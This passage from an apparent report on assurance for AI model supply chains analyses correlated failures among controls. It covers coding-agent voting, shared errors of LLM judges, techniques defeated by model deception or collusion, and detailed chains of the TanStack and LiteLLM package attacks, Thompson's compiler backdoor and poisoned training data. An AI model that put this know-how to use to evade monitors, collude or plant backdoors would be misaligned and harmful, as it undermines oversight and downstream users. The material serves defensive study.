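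Ron and colleagues also tried majority voting with every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group, and they call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures each.

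Voting helped little against the shared mistake. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. So once two of the three programs had the same fault, the third could almost never correct them.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a wider study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages. They left out problems that were too easy or too hard to be informative, and programs that failed any of three basic tests. On ordinary test inputs, 66% of the pairs they compared shared significantly more failures than they would if failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest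 permitted input, 72% did.

| Programs voting | Reliability | Share of the gain expected from independence | Same share if one model wrote them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | – | – |
| 3 | 90% | 43% | 27% |
| 5 | 91% | 44% | 24% |

Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages, and changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. But no combination did better than the best single model. The most reliable pair reached 97%, while one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 98% alone. When controls vote, a company that can identify its best control may therefore gain more from using it well than from combining it with weaker ones. This does not apply when each control can stop a model on its own.

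Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault, which produced different symptoms on different inputs. Two controls that miss different attacks in a small trial may likewise share a weakness that the trial didn't reveal.

These experiments apply best to several controls of the same kind. For example, if two auditors write their own software for replaying training steps, but both work from a specification that omits the optimizer's running averages, both would accept a run in which the trainer had tampered with those averages. The experiments are a weaker guide to pairs such as a data audit and an evaluation, which examine different things by different methods. They give good reason to doubt that such pairs are independent, but the company shouldn't use the figures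 of 3.7 times and 44% in its calculation.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Developers often use one language model to score another's answers, and may use several such judges for safety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349.

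When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. But a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

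These figures apply only to cases where both models are wrong, so they are not joint miss probabilities. Suppose the letter-sorter misfiles 100 letters and the judge also gets 40 of these wrong. With 60% agreement, the judge would give 24 of them the same wrong label as the sorter and mark those errors as correct. If it instead chose at random among three wrong labels, it would approve about 13. To estimate how many errors the judge will approve, the company needs both the rate of agreement and the number of letters that both models get wrong.

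Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used some of the models as judges. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of better models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. They recommend checking each combination of judge and model against answers known to be correct.

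In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models answered more than 12,000 questions, and all of them got the same 160 wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer. Some of the 160 may have had a faulty answer key, but the result otherwise matches what Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts when a few inputs are hard for every system. Using a 38th model of the same kind to judge the answers would probably not have helped much with these questions.

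Evidence on whether better models share more mistakes is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by stronger models overlapped less in which tests they failed. The two studies measured different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. Neither result is enough to safely predict how today's leading models would behave as judges, so the company would have to measure how often the models it uses make the same mistakes.

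Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 employers interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared error doesn't explain the whole increase. Still, the result shows that 20 AI reviewers can provide far fewer than 20 separate chances of a different verdict.

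### Comparing controls without numbers

A company that has no measurements can still look for conditions that would defeat several controls. Dung and Mai did this for seven techniques meant to keep highly capable AI systems from causing harm. They asked whether each technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions:

- **Cost.** Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique.
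- **Capability.** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception.** Early in its development, a model starts pretending to share its developers' aims.
- **Collusion.** AI systems work together to defeat the technique.
- **Spreading misbehaviour.** Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Hard evaluation.** Judging an answer isn't much easier than producing it.
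- **Bad generalisation.** A model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the better ones | Capability, deception, spreading misbehaviour, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
| AI feedback | An AI model rates the answers using written rules | The same five, plus collusion |
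| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | The same six as AI feedback |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | Capability, collusion, spreading misbehaviour, hard evaluation, bad generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust patterns in the model's internal activity | Deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
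| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger one on the results | Cost, bad generalisation |

The first three techniques are cheap enough for developers to use, but the same five conditions can make all three fail, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering share only one such condition, bad generalisation, so Dung and Mai see promise in combining them. However, nobody has shown that debate works in a leading AI system or that the two techniques are compatible. Every technique except Scientist AI is vulnerable to bad generalisation.

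Counting shared conditions is only a rough guide. Two techniques that share five unlikely conditions may still rarely fail together, while a single likely condition could defeat two techniques that share nothing else. Unlike the other conditions, cost makes developers less likely to use a technique rather than less likely to succeed with it. Some of the marks are also doubtful. Dung and Mai list iterated amplification in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They describe the analysis as exploratory and expect to revise it.

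The method suits supply-chain controls better than the individual marks do. The company could ask which of its audit, replay, evaluation and signature check would fail if the fine-tuning firm lied to its auditors, or if the poison read like an ordinary letter. When one condition would defeat every control facing a particular attack, the company should treat that condition as a shared event in the common-cause calculation instead of multiplying the controls' miss probabilities. If the condition holds in 5% of those attacks, the joint miss probability is at least 5%, however well the controls work the rest of the time.

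## What makes supply-chain controls fail together, and how can they be separated?

In the common-cause calculation, one event disabled two controls because both ran on the same server. Controls can share more than a server, so the table lists six kinds of shared cause, each with an invented example from the letter-sorting company's supply chain.

| Shared cause | How it could defeat several controls at once |
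|---|---|
| Build platform | An intruder on the fine-tuning firm's server alters the model, the test report and the signature |
| Credentials | One administrator's password opens the training data, the test results and the signing service |
| Software tools | The trainer and the auditor use the same library, which has a hidden fault |
| Data and test sources | The clerks who labelled the training letters also labelled the test letters |
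| Evaluator models | The AI judge makes the same mistakes as the letter-sorter |
| Organisation | A manager with a deadline waives both the audit and the second approval |

In 2026 attackers exploited several of these causes in three incidents, one at TanStack and two at LiteLLM. All three involved software packages, not model weights, but developers build and run models with packages like these.

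### Malicious packages with valid provenance

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. They stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. According to SLSA, the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The malicious TanStack versions carried valid signed provenance that correctly named the project's repository and release process.

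TanStack's Tanner Linsley wrote a postmortem the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. He describes three weaknesses that the attacker had to combine:

1. One of the project's automated jobs ran code that outside contributors had proposed, and ran it with the project's own trusted status.
2. That job shared a cache with the job that publishes releases. A cache is a store of downloaded components that makes later builds faster, and the attacker's code left altered components in it.
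3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the altered components, and their code took its short-lived login and used it to upload packages directly to npm.

The first job had read-only permissions, which were meant to keep it separate, but they did not cover writing to the cache, so the two jobs were less separate than they looked.

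Short-lived logins did not help, because the attacker's code was running inside the release job while the login was valid. InfoQ (2026) reports that some developers therefore see such logins as both a protection and a risk. The logins leave no long-lived key to steal, but a compromised job can use them to publish every package linked to the repository.

One of TanStack's own controls did react. The altered components made the release job's tests fail, so the job skipped its normal publishing step. But the attacker's code did not use that step, and the failed tests didn't alert anyone.

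Outsiders who examined the published packages found the attack; TanStack had no alert on its own releases. Kurmi (2026) reported that day, in *TanStack npm Packages Compromised*, that the security company StepSecurity had flagged several TanStack packages with its scanner for new open-source releases. Linsley credits Kurmi with the discovery in one passage and a researcher with the username carlini in another. He says carlini posted a full analysis about 20 minutes after the packages appeared, though his timeline suggests about 30 minutes after the first batch.

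SLSA recommends an alert for any package published during a failed job. The first failed job ended eight seconds after the first batch appeared on npm, and the second batch followed five and a half minutes later. An automatic block could therefore have stopped about half of the malicious versions, but a person would have had to react within minutes.

### Was it level 3?

According to SLSA's own analysis, the malicious packages' provenance had valid signatures but did not meet SLSA's level 3, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. Several reports had put it at level 3. At that level, the platform must prevent a build from putting false entries in another build's cache, reaching the platform's signing secrets, or influencing the environment of a later build. The platform behind TanStack's releases did not prevent any of these.

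Linsley's postmortem describes the same shared cache and stolen login that SLSA does, so the evidence supports SLSA in blaming the platform instead of its own specification, even though SLSA has an interest in doing so.

The remedy is isolated signing, in which a service outside the build holds the signing identity and signs the provenance. Each build also gets its own cache or shares one only with builds that have identical inputs. A malicious build can still corrupt its own output.

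Isolation slows builds, because they can reuse less earlier work, and gives developers less freedom. To reach SLSA level 3 on GitHub, developers currently have to use a shared release procedure instead of writing their own. SLSA acknowledges that this moves trust to whoever controls that procedure. It treats the first weakness, running outsiders' code with trusted status, as outside its scope.

### When the scanner is the way in

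LiteLLM, the library for calling language models, often handles a company's keys for many providers. The first attack on it, in March 2026, came through Trivy, an open-source scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own code for security flaws.

- **Late February.** Attackers stole an access token from the Trivy project by exploiting a misconfigured job of the same type as TanStack's, according to Akamai.
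- **1 March.** Trivy's developers disclosed the theft and replaced their credentials, but Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* says that they missed some and the attackers kept access.
- **19 March.** The attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of its GitHub add-on to malicious code.
- **24 March.** LiteLLM's release pipeline downloaded the new Trivy, which stole the token that LiteLLM used for publishing. The attackers then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages.

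The malicious scanner stole credentials first and then ran the normal scan, so the job seemed to finish as usual. The two LiteLLM versions were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* reports that they were discovered because one crashed inside a code editor. In August the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

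LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner where it could access both the code and the publishing token, although scanning the code doesn't require the token. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reports that LiteLLM's script always installed the newest Trivy without checking its hash.

A control can add more risk than it removes. Suppose a project has a 2% chance each year of releasing something dangerous, and a scanner halves this to 1%. If the scanner can also reach the publishing token and has a 0.5% chance of being malicious, the total risk is about 1.5%. If the chance that the scanner is malicious is 1%, it provides no net benefit, and above 1% the project would be safer without it. Running the scanner on a machine without the token brings the total risk back to about 1%.

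Adding a second scanner might have made things worse. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that on 23 March attackers used the same infrastructure against KICS, a scanner from another company. A project that let both scanners access its keys would have given the same attackers two ways in.

Another remedy is pinning, which means installing only a chosen version with a known hash. LiteLLM says that people who used its official Docker image (a ready-made package of the program and its dependencies) were safe in March because that image pins its dependencies. Pinning a version label alone is not enough, since the attackers had moved Trivy's labels. Somebody also has to approve each update, and until then the project misses new security fixes. Pinning gives no protection if the pinned version was malicious from the start.

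According to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*, LiteLLM paused releases for a week after the March attack and rebuilt its pipeline with help from the security firms Mandiant and Veria Labs. The new pipeline ran tests and scans in isolated environments and published releases from a separate repository. LiteLLM also replaced its long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones and began signing its Docker images.

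### Two approvals, one thief

Seven months later, on 21 October, the rebuilt pipeline itself built, signed and published a malicious version. The attacker got in with a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally put in a public repository in May (Jensen and Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, the team noticed the mistake and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. The key opened an experimental system that held the organisation owner's GitHub token, which the attacker used to obtain the tokens of two more engineers.

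According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, LiteLLM's releases had required an account tied to one laptop in its office. In the week of the attack, the team had relaxed the rule so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes LiteLLM's reason, "to accommodate the temporary push for more frequent releases". The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it.

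The two approvals were not independent, because one leaked key had led to both tokens. On the day of the attack, though, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". It later warned that parts of this early account were wrong. The old rule might have stopped the attack, since an attacker cannot copy a laptop over the internet. But the attacker had used the owner's token to switch off other protections, so he might have been able to change this rule too.

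Requiring several approvals works much better when key thefts are independent. TanStack had seven people who could publish packages, and Linsley counts each as a target for a thief. Suppose each of seven people has a 2% chance per year of losing their key to the same attacker. The last column adds a 1% chance of one event that exposes all seven keys.

| Approvals needed | Attacker gets enough keys, separate thefts only | With the shared event as well |
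|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 13% | 14% |
| 2 of 7 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.03% | 1.0% |

Requiring a second approval removes most of the risk. A third adds little protection if one event can expose every key, so it would be better to keep each key on its own hardware device, with no shared backup or administrator.

Approvers also have to check something, such as whether the release matches a build made elsewhere. Otherwise, the second approval only means that an attacker has to steal another key. The main drawback is delay, especially when a security fix is urgent, and this was LiteLLM's reason for loosening its rule. A project also still depends on whoever can change the rule, so changing it should require at least as many approvals as a release.

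### Rebuilding somewhere else

In SLSA's analysis, a poisoned cache like TanStack's would not reach an independent rebuilder's machines, so the rebuilt package would differ from the malicious one. Rebuilding from the official source would also have produced mismatches in the LiteLLM attacks. In March, the malicious versions had no corresponding release in LiteLLM's official repository. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in October the official source was clean, but the pipeline built from a copy in "Berri-AI/litellm", which has a hyphen that the real "BerriAI/litellm" lacks.

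The table compares three checks that users could have made. It assumes that the packages were reproducible.

| Check | TanStack, May | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the usual publisher release it? | Misses the attack | Misses it | Misses it |
| Does the build record name the expected source? | Misses it | Detects it only if genuine releases normally have a record | Detects it |
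| Does it match an independent rebuild? | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |

The October result in the middle row is based on the build record for LiteLLM's Docker image. A more careful attacker might also have avoided the lookalike name. The rebuild is therefore the strongest of the three checks, but most Python packages fail an exact rebuild even without an attack, so a mismatch would not have raised suspicion. For the check to be useful, LiteLLM would first have to make its builds reproducible.

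A rebuild also takes time. In October the malicious Python package received about 49,000 downloads in less than two hours online. A company could install only from a rebuilder it trusts, or wait a day before installing any new release, which would probably have avoided all three attacks. Both options delay security fixes, and waiting works only if someone else examines new releases in the meantime.

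Rebuilders still use the original publisher's source code and download any outside components it specifies. If either contains malicious code, every rebuild will contain it too, and the hashes will match. Rebuilders may also share a cloud provider, an operating system or a compiler.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates source code into a form the computer can run. Compilers have source code too, and developers usually compile each new version with an older one. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed how this practice could hide a backdoor.

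1. Someone changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that checks logins. Anyone reading the compiler's source could see the change.
2. He then adds a second change. Whenever the compiler recognises its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiles this version once and deletes both changes from the source.

The source is now clean, but the compiler still inserts both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. Someone could read every line of the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong. If a hundred rebuilders used this compiler to build the login program on separate machines, they could get identical files, all containing the secret password. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

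*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (David A. Wheeler, 2005) describes a practical defence that requires a second compiler from a different origin. Suppose we suspect compiler A and have its source code, and compiler B is the second compiler.

1. Compiler B compiles the source of A. The result, A1, is a different file from A because B translates differently. But if B is honest, A1 does what the source says.
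2. A1 compiles the source of A again. The result is A2.
3. We compare A2 with the original A, bit for bit.

If A contains no hidden changes, A and A1 are translations of the same program and behave the same way, so they will produce the same file from the same source code if compilation is deterministic. A2 will then be identical to A, provided that A was originally made by compiling its own source with the same settings. If A contains Thompson's hidden changes and B does not insert them, A2 will lack them and the comparison will fail.

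Compiler B can be slow and can even have its own backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't affect the test. To pass the test, an attacker has to put the same hidden changes into both compilers. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler proved the method formally and used it on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers.

The method works only if B can compile A's source and someone can recreate the exact conditions under which A was built. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, which could be malicious. If both compilers run on the same computer, a corrupted operating system could interfere with both, so it is better to use two machines with different processors and operating systems.

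### Different hardware and tools for models

A second toolchain would be most practical at the quantization step of the letter-sorting model's supply chain. With fused arithmetic switched off, the company could quantize the model once on a PC and once on a Mac, using different compilers for the quantizing program, and compare hashes. If the hashes match, an attacker who had corrupted one of the compilers or machines would have had to make exactly the same change through the other. This requires little more than a second machine and somebody's time. But both machines would run llama.cpp, so a fault in its source would affect both copies.

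Training is harder to separate. ReplayAudit's auditors have to use the trainer's type of GPU and software, so they share any faults in them. Open-1B's auditors can use other chips, though allowing this makes training much slower, and they all rely on Gensyn's library of mathematical operations. To remove that dependence, another team would have to write a second library that gives the same results down to the last bit. Even then, the two teams might make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

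### Tests that share the data's faults

A test set can contain the same errors as the training data. Suppose the fine-tuning firm sets aside 3,000 of its letters for testing and trains on the rest. The clerks who gave low priority to complaints in poor English labelled both sets, so the model gets a perfect score by copying their bias. An auditor who compares the two sets of labels will find them consistent. The company could avoid this by collecting new letters and paying other people to label them without seeing the clerks' decisions, though the new labellers may still share some of the clerks' assumptions.

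Letters that appear in both sets cause a different problem. If 2,400 of the 3,000 test letters were also in the training data, only the other 600 show how the model handles new letters. By the rule of three, a perfect score then gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.5% on the error rate for new letters, not 0.1%.

A private test set reduces this risk and makes it harder for an attacker to practise against the test. But outsiders cannot see whether the test is fair, and a tester could choose questions that favour a particular model. The tester can partly address this by publishing a hash of the test set before receiving the model, then releasing the questions after retiring them. Tests also become less private with use. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider sees each question as soon as the tester asks it. Anyone relying on the result still has to trust the tester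 to keep the questions secret.

The same dependence can affect a search for known harmful material. An auditor who checked LAION's cleaned image dataset against the same lists LAION had used would find nothing, even if many harmful images missing from those lists remained. To learn more, the auditor would need a newer list from another organisation or a different method, such as image classifiers, which raise more false alarms.

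### Judges with the same blind spots

Judges bought from different suppliers may still fail together, because Kim and colleagues found that such models can share mistakes. The company would have to test each judge on the letter-sorter's known mistakes and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

A person can check the judge without relying on any model by re-marking 300 randomly chosen letters that the judge approved. If they find no mistakes, the error rate among approved letters is probably below 1%. At one minute a letter, this takes five hours. The person must not be one of the biased clerks and should not see the judge's verdict first. Ordinary software can replace the judge where a fixed rule can decide the answer, such as whether a letter contains an account number, though the rule may contain a mistake.

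Even judges with different blind spots can depend on the same software. A company might send questions to three models from three providers through a single LiteLLM gateway. The October malware looked for the provider keys stored in such gateways. There is no report that it changed any model's answers, but an attacker who controlled the gateway could have altered all three verdicts. Connecting to at least one judge directly would prevent this, but the company would have to maintain a second connection.

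### Auditors from outside

LiteLLM's October incident also had organisational causes. One team made the leaked key public, failed to revoke it and loosened the release rule, so it was responsible for several of the protections that failed. An outside auditor could have asked in June whether the team had revoked every key it had marked in May. This works only if the auditor decides what to examine.

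LiteLLM hired outside firms after the March attack. It reports that Mandiant helped with the forensic review and that Veria Labs audited its proxy, the server program that passes requests to models. The October attacker got in through a different system, using a key that leaked two months after the March attack. An audit of one product could not be expected to find this, so anyone relying on an audit needs to know what it covered and when.

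Auditors also depend on the evidence they receive. Grafana Labs, a software company affected by the TanStack attack, let Mandiant search its logs directly. According to Grafana Labs, Mandiant found "no evidence of code tampering" in the software delivered to users. Direct access is better than a summary chosen by the company, but it relies on the logs being complete. In the October LiteLLM attack, the attacker used a third engineer's account to delete the records of the release jobs. A project can protect its logs by copying them immediately to a service where its own staff cannot delete them, but it then has to pay for the storage and trust the people who run the service.

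Payment can also weaken an auditor's independence. If the fine-tuning firm chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Several customers could instead hire the auditor jointly, with the right to publish the findings without the firm's approval. This costs the customers money and still requires the firm's cooperation, including showing confidential letters to someone it did not choose.

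Few organisations can check all the evidence about every component they use. SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier check the evidence once and publish a signed summary for others to use. This saves a lot of repeated work but creates a new shared cause of failure, because everyone who relies on the summary will accept any mistake the verifier makes. Two companies that hire different auditors face a similar problem if both auditors rely on the same verifier. For the threats that matter most, at least one of the auditors should check the original files.

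## How confident can one be in the combined case?

With the earlier illustrative figures, a model that passes all four controls has a 0.19% chance of being compromised. The company in the letter-sorting example also has to consider the chance that the argument behind this figure is wrong, perhaps because of an overlooked threat or an arithmetic error.

### Doubt about the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the chance of harm if the argument is sound. The overall chance is

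P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the company sees a 10% chance of a serious flaw in its argument. If there is one, the checks don't reduce the risk, which stays at its original 1%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.19% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.27%.

This correction is modest, but it is much larger when the calculated risk is tiny. A company that wrongly treated all four controls as backups for one another would calculate a risk of about 0.001%. The same 10% doubt raises that to 0.1%, nearly 100 times as much. Below a certain point, lowering the calculated figure hardly changes the real risk, and the company would do better to have someone check the argument.

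Serious flaws are not rare even in published science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

The company may not know how likely a compromise would be if its argument were wrong. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, make the worst-case assumption that failure would then be certain. If an expert has doubt *x* that a failure probability is below *y*, the overall chance of failure is at most *x* + *y* − *xy*. Suppose the company is 95% confident that the risk of compromise is below 0.2%. The bound is then 0.05 + 0.002 − 0.0001, or about 5.2%. To bring it below 1%, the company would need to be 99.2% confident in the same claim. This is a harsh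 bound. Milder assumptions are possible, but the researchers say they are harder to defend.

They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety-critical system. Three were very doubtful. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands. Their beliefs still implied an average failure probability of about one in 100, because they put the remaining 10% of their belief on much higher failure rates.

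### An assurance case for the letter-sorter

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. Here, the company claims that its model was trained as declared on acceptable data, and that the copy it runs passed the stated tests. The table covers the case where the company has made its own quantized copy and the fine-tuning firm has cooperated with auditors.

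| Subclaim | Evidence | Main assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model is sound | The developer's signature and description | The developer was honest and careful | Someone finds a backdoor in another model made from the same weights |
| The firm's letters are lawful and free of poison | An auditor read all 20,000 | The auditor would recognise poison | An odd phrase in unrelated letters turns out to be a trigger |
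| The declared fine-tuning produced the firm's weights | An outsider replayed every step | The software that both sides used is sound | One step doesn't match |
| The running copy comes from those weights | Signature check; matching quantization on two machines | Nobody stole the firm's account or changed the file later | The running file has a different hash |
| The running copy passed the tests | The company's tests of that exact file | The test letters resemble real ones and have correct labels | Staff find far more errors in daily use than the tests allow |

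Writing down the defeating findings in advance makes it harder to explain them away later. It also tells staff what to look for.

The company has almost no evidence about the original model's data and training. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to handle such an assumption. The company can make its claim conditional, saying that its model is acceptable provided that the original was. Or it can estimate its confidence in the original model and include that in the total, counting the doubt only once. The conditional claim is more honest here, because any estimate would be a guess, but managers still have to decide whether they can accept the condition.

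One can also doubt whether the evidence supports the claim. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) treats this separately from doubt about whether the evidence is trustworthy. If the company has 95% confidence in its test report but only 80% confidence that good test results mean good results on real letters, the paper's method gives an overall confidence of 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%.

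### Two arguments for the same claim

All the subclaims in the table have to be true. A leg, by contrast, is a separate argument for the same claim, so it can still support that claim if another leg fails. For example, an audit of the letters and a search for triggers in the finished model are two legs for the claim that fine-tuning did not add a backdoor. Engineers used two legs in the case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

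In *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003), Bloomfield and Littlewood studied how much a second leg adds to confidence. A revised version, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004), gives an example in which each leg's assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and its evidence leaves a 10% doubt even if the assumption is true.

1. With one leg, the assumption is false 10% of the time. To be cautious, the calculation treats the claim as false in all those cases.
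2. In the other 90%, the remaining doubt is 10%, which adds 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%.
3. The total doubt is 19%, so confidence is 81%.

With two legs, the claim loses all its support only if both assumptions are false. If the chance of that is *r*, the total doubt is *r* + 0.1 × (1 − *r*).

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10%, because they are always false together | 81% |
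| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1%, as with independent assumptions | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

Confidence cannot exceed 90% because the calculation treats two sound legs as no stronger than one. If two sound legs instead made the claim certain, and their assumptions were independent, confidence would be 97.2%, which Bloomfield and Littlewood call perhaps unrealistically optimistic. The right figure is probably in between, so the company has to determine how the two legs' evidence combines as well as how their assumptions are related.

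The kind of leg also matters. A mathematical proof leaves no doubt if its assumptions hold. Adding a proof with a 10% chance of a false assumption to the testing leg raises confidence from 81% to 98.1%, if the two legs' assumptions are independent. Replaying every training step is the closest the company can get to such a proof, but it supports only the claim about how the company trained the model.

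### When the second leg helps little

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines an argument with two legs, testing and verification. The claim is that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The testing leg consists of 4,602 tests without a recorded failure. This leg depends on an oracle, the person or program that decides whether each result is correct. The verification leg checks the system against its specification, which may itself be wrong.

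The model links the two doubts because people who misunderstand what a system should do may write both a wrong specification and a wrong oracle. It also assumes that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes verification against a wrong specification.

In one example, the specification and the oracle each had a 20% chance of being wrong, and there was a 10% chance that both were wrong. The table compares the remaining doubt in this example with the doubt the same formula gives if the errors are independent, which lowers the chance that both are wrong to 4%.

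| Doubts about specification and oracle | Testing alone | Verification alone | Both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.074 | 0.12 | 0.062 |
| Independent | 0.066 | 0.12 | 0.032 |

Adding verification to testing halves the remaining doubt if the doubts are independent, but removes only about a sixth of it if they are correlated. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, two legs that each left a doubt of 0.12 left only 0.045 when combined. In that example, the specification and the oracle were wrong together 10% of the time, less often than the 17.5% expected if their errors were independent.

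The company should therefore ask what its two legs have in common, such as a shared list of suspicious phrases, before paying for both.

### Good results that lower confidence

A perfect test score can lower confidence in a model. Suppose the company expects its model to misfile one letter in 500, which it considers acceptable. The fine-tuning firm also supplies the scoring program, and the company thinks there is a 1% chance that this program is broken and marks every answer correct. If it is broken, the firm is probably careless, so the company puts the chance that the model is acceptable in that case at only 50%. Before testing, the company is 99.5% confident that the model is acceptable.

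The company then tests 3,000 letters, and the scorer reports no errors. A working scorer should have found about six, and the chance of it finding none is 0.25%. A broken scorer would certainly report none. The result raises the chance that the scorer is broken to about 80% and lowers confidence in the model to about 60%.

Littlewood and Wright found the same effect in their model. In one case, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence in the claim from 0.996 to 0.668. The hypothetical expert had expected a good but imperfect system that would fail about seven of those tests. A broken oracle was a more likely explanation for the perfect record, and a broken oracle also made a wrong specification and a bad system more likely.

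Adding a second good leg to a good first one can even lower confidence. In another case, testing alone raised confidence from 0.80 to 0.9996 and verification alone raised it to 0.966, but both together gave only 0.967. The expert had expected verification against a correct specification to expose some fault, so when the system passed, the expert's probability that the specification was wrong rose from about 0.03% to nearly 4%.

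The researchers acknowledge that some of these starting beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would run into the problem. They looked for a case in which adding testing to successful verification lowered confidence, and found none. Still, the company can guard against suspiciously good results by giving the scorer 100 deliberately wrong answers, because a scorer that passes them all is broken regardless of the model.

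### Keeping belief and uncertainty apart

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly divided or that there isn't any. Subjective logic distinguishes the two by giving each claim three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd and colleagues calculate them from *r* favourable observations, *s* unfavourable ones and a prior weight *W*, which controls how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty:

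- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*).

With the usual prior weight of 2, eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 8/(8 + 2) = 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.20. If a second source also has eight favourable observations, the combined result depends on where those observations came from.

| Relation between the sources | Method | Belief | Uncertainty |
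|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Cumulative fusion, which adds the observations: 16/18 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Same evidence repeated | Averaging fusion, which averages them: 8/10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The higher figure is justified only if the two auditors each checked eight letters and had none in common. If four letters appeared in both reports, the auditors would have checked 12 different letters, and counting each once would give 12/14, or 0.86. Neither method in the table gives this answer, so the company has to trace the evidence back to its source before combining it.

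### Why a score should not decide the release

Herd and colleagues concede that evidence is often not independent, for example when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. Each link in the argument also needs its own confidence figures, so a large case takes a lot of work. They cite a recent study in which the main concerns about such methods were the extra effort and poor guidance.

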